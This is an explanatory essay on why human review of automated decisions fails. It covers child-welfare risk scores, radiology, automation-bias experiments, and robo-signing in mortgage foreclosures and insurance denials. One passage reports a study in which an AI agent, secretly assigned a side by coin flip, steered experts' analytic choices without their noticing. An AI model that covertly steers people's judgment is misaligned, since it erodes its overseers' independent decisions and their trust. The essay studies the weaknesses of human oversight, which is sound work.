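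Users don't necessarily do this, even when they can see the numbers. Child-protection workers in Douglas County, Colorado, had a tool that gave reports of suspected abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Beside the score, the screen showed the predicted percentage of children at each level whom the authorities would remove from home within two years. That was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. The team could see the score in some of these meetings.

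The researchers found no sign in the transcripts that the teams had agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate. Workers discussed only the scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", although even a 20 meant that removal was less likely than not. Workers generally ignored scores in the middle of the scale, and a high score changed the decision in only two cases. The study covered one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the percentages differed only moderately in the middle of the scale. Still, even after three hours of training, showing workers a probability was not enough to make them use it.

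### What child-welfare screeners knew

A similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how hard it is to know what a number is the probability of. Call screeners there take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and recommend whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors.

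The tool predicted adverse events over two years, chiefly the child's removal from home. The screeners mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. They were generally aware of the difference, and several therefore considered the score barely relevant to their decision. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how the county expected them to. One screener also saw a circularity in the prediction, since only the agency can remove a child and its involvement makes removal more likely.

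The p in the formula should be the probability that this child needs an investigation now. The tool predicts the chance of removal within two years, which is a different quantity even if perfectly calibrated. Because the screeners knew what the tool predicted, they could at least discount its score.

The workers knew much less about why the tool gave a particular score. The county had published documentation online but deliberately told workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the scores they wanted. So the workers experimented. They bet on what a score would be, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were right, but they thought that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when additional children lowered it.

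The screeners had plenty of information about the families. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score.

For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, and some of its displayed scores were too high or too low. This made it possible to see how often screeners corrected the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. They were picking out the more dangerous cases among calls with similar displayed scores.

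Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. If a call's removal score was 18 or more, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners sent 66 percent of these calls for investigation, and 57 percent of those that scored 18 or more only because of the fault.

A "correct" score in this study is only what the tool would have calculated from the right inputs, so it doesn't prove that the child was in danger. Investigators' decisions after a visit provide a partial check. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls in the 11 to 15 band, compared with 15 percent of the others. According to the county's human services department (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, investigators never see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly.

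De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the screeners could still hear the call and look up the original records, where the family's history was correct. The screeners also had experience deciding without the tool. This explanation is plausible, and what Kawakami and colleagues saw in the office supports it. But no one tested whether screeners would do worse without the call or the records, so we can't tell from the study how much of the success came from having that information.

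Keeping the score from investigators also limits it to a single use, so that a number good enough to justify a visit does not become a reason to remove a child. But supervisors who sent out an investigator because of a high score found it hard to explain the decision to a colleague who couldn't see the score.

Two randomised trials have since tested what happens when workers get a score as well as their usual information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports in another county, where teams could consult a score for some families but not others. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that they also considered whether a visit would help, which a risk score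 does not measure. They estimate that teams with a score did better than the score alone would have done, but they could not test this directly because letting the tool decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports similar results from 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual case records directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials are good evidence that informed reviewers can benefit from a machine's prediction. Neither trial withheld the case records from any reviewers, so the results don't measure the harm of leaving reviewers uninformed.

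### Clinical information in radiology

Radiology offers more direct comparisons, because researchers can give the same people the same images with and without context. A radiologist usually interprets a scan for another doctor, who may or may not mention the patient's symptoms and the question the scan should help answer. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of how such information affects the report. Most had radiologists read a set of images twice. Of the 16 studies that looked at accuracy, most found that it improved with clinical information, and two found no change. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9.

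Symptoms and medical history are mostly information about grounds, while the doctor's question is closer to information about downstream use. The question can have a large effect on what radiologists report. In one study in the review, which used X-rays of children with feeding tubes, radiologists reported the tube's position in 134 of 141 cases when the doctor asked where it was, but in only 4 of 13 when the doctor didn't ask. In a study of neck scans, radiologists always described abnormalities of the vertebral arteries, which run up the neck to the brain, when the doctor asked about them, and never did otherwise.

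The second group in the feeding-tube study was very small, but the results show that reporting p isn't always enough. A radiologist can't pass on the probability of a finding they didn't think to report. In the face-match example, the question is the same for both uses, so reporting p is enough. When the use determines what to look for, the reviewer has to know the use before starting.

Information can help a reviewer see better or just make them more willing to say yes. In a 1981 chest X-ray study included in the review, a history suggesting an abnormality raised readers' detection rate from 38 to 84 percent. But the history had also suggested the abnormality in all nine false positives. The readers seem to have accepted weaker evidence for what they expected to find, which would increase both detections and false positives even if they saw no better than before.

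A newer study of tuberculosis in children, *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, found a different pattern. Three experts reread X-rays of 75 children, this time with some clinical information. The share of tuberculosis cases they detected rose from 38.9 to 50 percent, and the share of other children they correctly cleared rose from 87.9 to 97 percent. Diagnosing tuberculosis more readily could not have raised both shares, so the experts had become better at telling the two groups apart. Some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time, and one of the three detected slightly fewer cases than before.

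The size of the benefit varies a good deal. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists' accuracy in detecting primary tumours rose from 77 to 87 percent, and the least experienced gained most. *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features* found no significant improvement when three experienced radiologists tried to tell benign from malignant uterine tumours. *Radiology reporting* warns that people may overestimate the effect, citing a 1997 experiment in which accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent. According to Radiology Business, a larger recent review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues found a benefit in 15 of 22 studies.

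Agreement between readers can also give a false impression of accuracy. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography*, readers agreed much more about X-rays of the joints at the base of the spine once they had clinical information. But they then knew that the patients had been diagnosed with spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease that affects these joints, and may have interpreted the images to match the diagnosis.

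Incorrect context can make a reviewer less accurate. In one study that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and the radiologists' reports became less accurate in three of them. Timing also matters. Another study gave radiologists the history of young patients either before or after they looked at an X-ray. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their accuracy was 0.745 with the history beforehand, 0.693 with it afterwards and 0.675 without it. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. A reviewer who learns what an output is for only after checking it may need to check it again.

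## Automation bias, and how it differs from missing information

A reviewer may have all the information they need and still accept the machine's answer without checking it. This is automation bias, the best-known reason human review fails. It is easy to confuse with missing information because both can lead a reviewer to approve a bad output. But trying harder can help only when the cause is automation bias.

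### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, in research with NASA on automated cockpits. In *Automation*, a report on five experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The clerk who reviews matched records would make a commission error by confirming a match when the screen shows that one of the two people died years ago.

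In the first experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

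Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But they did worse when the aid failed, and those are the cases an organisation usually has a reviewer for. Dolan (2026) describes a similar pattern in a Wharton School study, where people who used AI to answer questions were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

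### Why people stop checking

One explanation for automation bias is that people rely on the machine to avoid the effort of checking. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe the bias as using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

Another explanation is that people learn to trust a machine that is usually right. This is often sensible, as the students' overall results show, but it doesn't help people notice when the machine is wrong. People can also depend too much on a machine without overrating it. Skitka's students thought the aid caught about 81 percent of events, when it caught 94 percent. Their view of who was responsible may have mattered more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, though they reported this feeling afterwards and may have been explaining their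 mistakes.

The third explanation is divided attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that people neglect to monitor a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. Experts do it as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita consider the design of the technology and the organisation around it as well as the user. A long queue of cases, for example, can also divide a reviewer's attention.

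Skitka also tested whether people who make commission errors overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. This time she told them how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no general preference for the computer. Another 69 students showed no general preference either in a similar story about a car. This suggests that people in the flight simulator had simply not checked. But it is easier to weigh two sources fairly on paper, with nothing else to do, than in a cockpit.

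Skitka tested whether telling people to check would make them do it, using 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Telling them they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "verify" beside each one. A second crew member didn't help either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

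### Two ways to miss an error

A simple model separates automation bias from missing information:

chance of catching an error = chance of looking properly × chance that the error is visible to someone who looks

An error is "visible" here if a careful person could find it using what the organisation provides. In an example with invented numbers, one reviewer is diligent and looks properly 90 percent of the time, but the screen shows so little that only 20 percent of errors are visible. A second reviewer is often distracted and looks properly only half the time, but has the full file, where 80 percent of errors are visible.

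| | Looks properly | Error is visible | Catches the error | With perfect attention | With a second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent, sees little | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.198 |
| Distracted, sees the full file | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The distracted reviewer catches more than twice as many errors as the diligent one. Perfect attention would double the distracted reviewer's catch rate but raise the diligent reviewer's only from 18 to 20 percent, because the diligent reviewer's screen doesn't show the other 80 percent of errors. Likewise, the clerk could not tell apart two strangers with the same name and birth date even after studying the screen for an hour.

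The last column assumes that the second reviewer sees the same material, is equally careful, and looks or fails to look independently of the first. That is optimistic, given Skitka's results with pairs. Even under these assumptions, a second reviewer adds less than two percentage points when the screen shows little.

The two factors affect each other. A reviewer who has looked carefully at hundreds of cases and never found anything wrong has good reason to stop looking, so poor information can cause what a manager later takes for laziness. The model also ignores false alarms. Someone who rejects everything catches every error, so the good outputs that a reviewer rejects need to be counted too.

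A practical way to tell the two failures apart is to give the same material to a rested expert who has plenty of time and doesn't see the machine's suggestion. If the expert finds the error, it was visible, and the reviewer either didn't look properly or deferred to the machine. If the expert can't find it, more vigilance would not have helped. Some experiments on doctors make this kind of comparison.

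### Doctors with a failing assistant

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the experiment, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The radiologists could see the images in both cases, so missing information probably doesn't explain most of the drop. But the AI was simulated, and a real product's error rate may be far from 12 in 40.

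A newer trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), tested whether doctors notice when a system gets worse. The 48 participants were physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up more than a third of the group. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI that they were told had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the pictures of the sound waves also came from different recordings than the sound, as an extra sign of malfunction.

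Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify the sound and state their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case for themselves so that they don't simply adopt the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues had reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

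The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was always wrong by then, so they were still usually overruling it. But in the last three blocks they did worse with the AI than the second group did before seeing its recommendation.

Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, physicians who had classified the sound first got 52 percent correct, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 physicians and individual scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that forcing does harm. Still, the result is the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues predicted.

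It also shows that the two-factor model leaves out the chance that a reviewer who has found an error sticks to that judgement. The physicians in the second group had listened to the recording and committed to an answer, and their own answers did not get significantly worse from block to block. They then gave up some correct answers when the AI disagreed. If reviewers stick to their judgement 70 percent of the time, a reviewer who looks properly 90 percent of the time and can see 80 percent of errors catches only about half of all errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

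The physicians deferred to the AI because their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed a change even when asked directly.

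The procedure also gave the physicians no feedback on whether an answer was correct, so a physician who disagreed with the AI could not find out who had been right. The only reliability figure available was the outdated one. The trial usually serves as evidence of automation bias, but some of the failure may be due to missing information. A version with feedback after each recording would show how much of it was.

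Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. They diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, this group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for physicians whose suggestions had no errors. This compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done without any.

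### Recommendations that discriminate

Reviewers can fail to correct a machine even if they don't follow it closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

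Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. Participants' decisions with the fair AI showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias, and their own prejudices still affected those decisions.

In an earlier account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so their behaviour is hard to describe as blind obedience. A reviewer who ignores a discriminatory recommendation and then follows their own prejudice has exercised independent judgement without making the result any fairer. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some of them lacked fitting intentions, which more attention or information would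 not necessarily supply.

Visibility probably mattered too. Discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, so a single recommendation to reject a foreign applicant may look reasonable. To see the pattern, a reviewer would need to know how the system treats similar applicants of other nationalities. Someone who sees one file at a time doesn't have this information, however carefully they read.

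### Experts and choices without a right answer

Most research on automation bias uses tasks with a correct answer, so that researchers can count errors. But much expert work involves choices between several reasonable options. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether experts make these choices themselves when they work with an AI agent.

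They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory service for farmers with the help of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code. The farming cooperative was fictional. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains, each participant had to make four choices about the analysis:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost,
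- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms,
- whether to assess all member farms or only those that had enrolled in the service,
- whether to give each farm equal weight or weight it by production.

They then had to recommend either expanding the service or ending it. For each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and the participants didn't know it had been assigned a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its assigned position.

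On the four choices about the analysis, participants sided with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Having an opinion beforehand offered limited protection, since participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. This fits the failure of cognitive forcing in the heart-sound trial, although the physicians in that trial gave up correct answers, whereas neither option was wrong in this study.

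The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the choices made along the way can still determine the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor weakness given the size of the main effect.

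The participants may have done nothing wrong. Each option was defensible, and an expert with no strong preference may reasonably accept a good argument. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 55 percent of analyses without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes.

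When the experts justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A board that questioned such an analyst would hear a sound argument without knowing that the agent had supplied it. If the board then asked a second analyst who used the same agent, it might mistake the analysts' agreement for independent confirmation.

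People often fail to recognise what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

Missing information also played a part in the Anthropic study. Participants could examine the agent's arguments and the data, but they could not see that a coin flip had decided which side the agent argued for. Reading the arguments more critically would not have revealed this, because the arguments were honest. An analyst could still have made a more independent choice by asking for the best case for the other option.

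### When people reject good advice

People don't always defer to machines. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of them from patients with a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 of these patients, but the cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with its help than without it.

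The AI did lead the cardiologists to refer more patients for further tests, agree with one another more and work faster. Perhaps they treated its finding as good enough for a referral but not for a diagnosis, which could be a sensible use of two decision thresholds. The study included only five cardiologists, so it is hard to tell.

The heart-sound trial contains both mistakes. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians who used it only 81 percent, so they must have overruled some of its correct recommendations. Once the AI became unreliable, the physicians were right more often than it was. Whether adding a human improves the result therefore depends on how good the AI is, which the physicians had trouble judging.

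The Parliament Magazine lists cases in which oversight works, such as drivers who take over from an autonomous car in danger and users who spot a chatbot's factual errors. The error is usually visible there, because the driver sees the road and the user already knows the fact. The screeners in Allegheny County, who corrected many faulty risk scores, could likewise hear the call and look up the family's records. The Parliament Magazine also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. That explanation may not have been the information they needed.

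### What a reviewer answers for

If automation bias is partly a failure to look, making people accountable should reduce it, and sometimes does, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who answered for other aspects of the task or for nothing. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, counts the study among those in which accountability improved performance, but notes that there is little research on people who work with automation.

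*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Results with professional pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same link for students and pilots. A sense of accountability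 may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, a manager can't make reviewers more careful by announcing that they are responsible.

Some pilots expected the instruments to agree with the automation and later "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. A forum that relies on a reviewer's memory of what they checked may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

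Checking takes time, so a reviewer whose manager counts the cases cleared per hour has a reason to check less. That reviewer is accountable for speed rather than accuracy, so the 2000 study gives no reason to expect better checking. If a careful check finds nothing in most cases, skipping it will usually improve the reviewer's record.

Accountability for accuracy also has limited effect when the reviewer lacks information. Suppose the clerk's manager announces that the clerk will answer for every wrongly stopped payment, and the clerk responds by looking properly 90 percent of the time instead of 50. If only 20 percent of false matches are detectable from the screen, the share that the clerk catches rises from 10 to 18 percent, and the clerk still misses the other 82 percent.

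A clerk who never hears which payments were wrongly stopped may respond to the threat of blame by rejecting any doubtful match. The clerk would then catch more false matches but also reject correct ones, without finding out how many.

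## Signing without knowing in mortgages, insurance, debt collection and licensed professions

Rubber-stamping a case means approving it routinely without examining it. From the outside, this resembles automation bias because both let bad outputs past a reviewer. But rubber-stamping is often the job as the employer set it up, rather than a tendency of the reviewer.

Approval tends to become routine when there are many cases, when refusing one takes more work than approving it, and when the next stage needs the signature but not the checking behind it. Suppose a signer gets 400 documents a day. Questioning one means writing to whoever prepared it, waiting for an answer and falling behind on the rest. The receiving office will return any unsigned document, but it can't tell from a signature how long the signer looked. Mortgage companies in the United States ran their foreclosures this way until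 2010, using technology no more advanced than a database.

### What a sworn signature is for

In 23 American states, lenders usually have to go to court before they can take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. A mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, normally brings the case. It asks for summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial because nobody genuinely disputes the facts.

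*Foreclosed Justice* (Cox, 2010), written testimony to a committee of Congress, explains that the person who signs a foreclosure affidavit must have personal knowledge of the facts. The affidavit, a sworn written statement, takes the place of testimony because no witness comes to court. At a trial, a lawyer could ask the witness how she knows that a payment never arrived. If the homeowner doesn't contest the case, the affidavit is the only evidence the judge has.

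Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who volunteered for homeowners in Maine, estimated that fewer than 6 percent of those who needed legal help could get it, so in most cases nobody was likely to question the signer. In Bovens's terms, the judge was a forum that skipped the questioning stage and accepted an oath instead.

### Ten thousand documents a month

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled such papers at GMAC Mortgage, then the country's fifth-largest servicer. Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit and left the signer's name blank. Stephan's staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to his cubicle in a folder with others. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from a Florida case, he estimated that he received about 10,000 documents a month, including affidavits, deeds and mortgage assignments. At 160 working hours a month, that leaves about 58 seconds for each.

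Six months later, Stephan told Cox how he handled an affidavit (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money set aside for taxes and insurance) with the figures in GMAC's computer system. He also looked at the borrower's name and at his own authority to sign for the company concerned. He didn't read the other paragraphs. He didn't inspect the attached loan documents or check that they were all there, although he was swearing that they were true copies. His staff then took the affidavit to a notary, who certified that Stephan had appeared in person when he had not.

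By then he was getting about 400 documents a day, and he estimated that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At that rate, 400 affidavits would have taken 33 to 67 hours. His estimate could be right only if fewer than a hundred of the documents were affidavits and the rest took him no time.

Stephan doesn't seem to have done this for money. He testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and that he thought GMAC's policies required his routine. His training as team leader was three days beside a colleague, with nothing in writing.

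He said he didn't know how the affidavits worked in court, but he knew that a judge would receive and rely on them. He knew much less about where their figures came from. He had never worked in the unit that recorded payments, and did not know how staff entered them or how GMAC made sure the entries were accurate. If someone had credited a payment to the wrong loan, the figure on his screen would also have been wrong, and comparing it with the affidavit would probably not have revealed the error.

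Everyone in the chain relied on somebody else's check. In 2009 Stephan agreed that he had taken it on trust that his team had checked the documents. But the team did not verify the information and trusted the outside lawyers to have got it right. The lawyers then filed the affidavit as the statement of a witness who knew the facts. GMAC later explained, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, that signers had relied on what other staff, agents and lawyers knew directly. Such reliance would be reasonable in most offices, and no large company could work without it, but a person who swears to personal knowledge is supposed to have checked the facts themselves.

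Cox thinks GMAC found it cheaper to pay Stephan to sign affidavits than to train enough employees to know the loans. The lawyers received a flat fee per case, and servicers graded them on speed and paid bonuses to the fastest. Most large servicers also made the lawyers communicate through a computer system and discouraged telephone calls, so a lawyer with doubts about an affidavit had no easy way to talk to the person who would swear to it.

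### How robo-signing came to light, and who paid

In 2006 a Florida judge had already found that GMAC submitted false testimony of the same kind, fined it and ordered it to change its practices. A company lawyer issued a directive, which Cox says nobody followed. The employee whose testimony had exposed the problem later became Stephan's supervisor.

Cox sent his transcript to other lawyers who were defending homeowners. GMAC asked the court in Maine to stop him and penalise him, but the court refused and penalised GMAC for bad faith instead. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, then halted evictions in 23 states. The practice became known as robo-signing, and other servicers did it too. A Florida foreclosure lawyer told HousingWire that all the servicers had people who "just sign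 everything in sight".

The extent of the harm is harder to establish. Ally said its internal review had found no factual errors in the affidavits about how much borrowers owed, whether they were behind or who owned the loan. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) examined about 2,800 files at 14 servicers and found that signers often had not checked the documents and did not know what they were attesting to. But the borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments, and the right party had brought the case.

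The examiners also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead because the borrower was legally protected as a member of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up with payments on a trial loan modification. They could not estimate how many such cases there were across the industry, and they had not analysed each loan's full payment history.

Someone who checked only the balance would have missed all of these cases, because the balance could be correct. Stephan testified that a loan modification would appear in the system he used, but he did not know whether the affidavits mentioned it. So he could have found at least some of these errors if he had looked for reasons not to foreclose, but that was not part of his routine.

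In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, agreed to a $25 billion settlement. According to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), $20 billion was help for borrowers, such as smaller debts and cheaper loans, and $5 billion was cash. $1 billion of the cash settled a separate investigation of Bank of America. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 were to share $1.5 billion. Kim's *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (2012) puts their number at about 750,000, which works out to about $2,000 each.

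Few individuals were punished. The best-known exception is Lorraine Brown, the chief executive of DocX, which prepared mortgage documents for servicers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* describes how DocX employees forged the signatures of authorised colleagues on more than a million documents. Temporary workers signed as well, some of them thousands of times a day. Forgery goes further than what Stephan did, but the prison sentence went to the person who had organised the signing, which fits Thompson's view that responsibility should follow the authority to change a flawed process. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that GMAC went on relying on documents Stephan had signed.

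### Cigna's doctors and the PxDx list

In many American states, a doctor must similarly review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system that proposed refusals for these reviews, so a doctor who approved its output was refusing a patient's claim.

Reviewing a claim properly used to cost Cigna more than many claims were worth. A nurse screened the claim, a company doctor known as a medical director looked at it, and a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna therefore paid many small bills without reviewing them properly.

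Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired to find savings, introduced a list of the tests and procedures the company would accept for each illness. The system became known as PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis on each claim against the list and sends claims that don't match to a medical director in batches. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds.

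When Cigna considered adding a nerve damage test to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for that test without review. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Those refusals would have lost money at the old cost of processing, but the low cost of signing them made them worthwhile.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the denials, and the busiest of them for 121,000. Every month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

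One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

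Van Terheyden was a doctor and unusually stubborn. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. PBS reports that insurers across the industry issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. When nobody appeals, the doctor who signed a refusal gets no indication that it was wrong, and a count of cases handled doesn't show it either.

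### What Cigna says, and what the courts have decided

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine procedures, and pointed out that patients had already received the care by the time it reviewed the bill. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), from a lawsuit in California, Cigna argued that its doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic claim information. It said the coverage policies were based on published medical research, so the doctors did not have to work out each answer from scratch. It also said the figure of 1.2 seconds was inaccurate, but did not give another.

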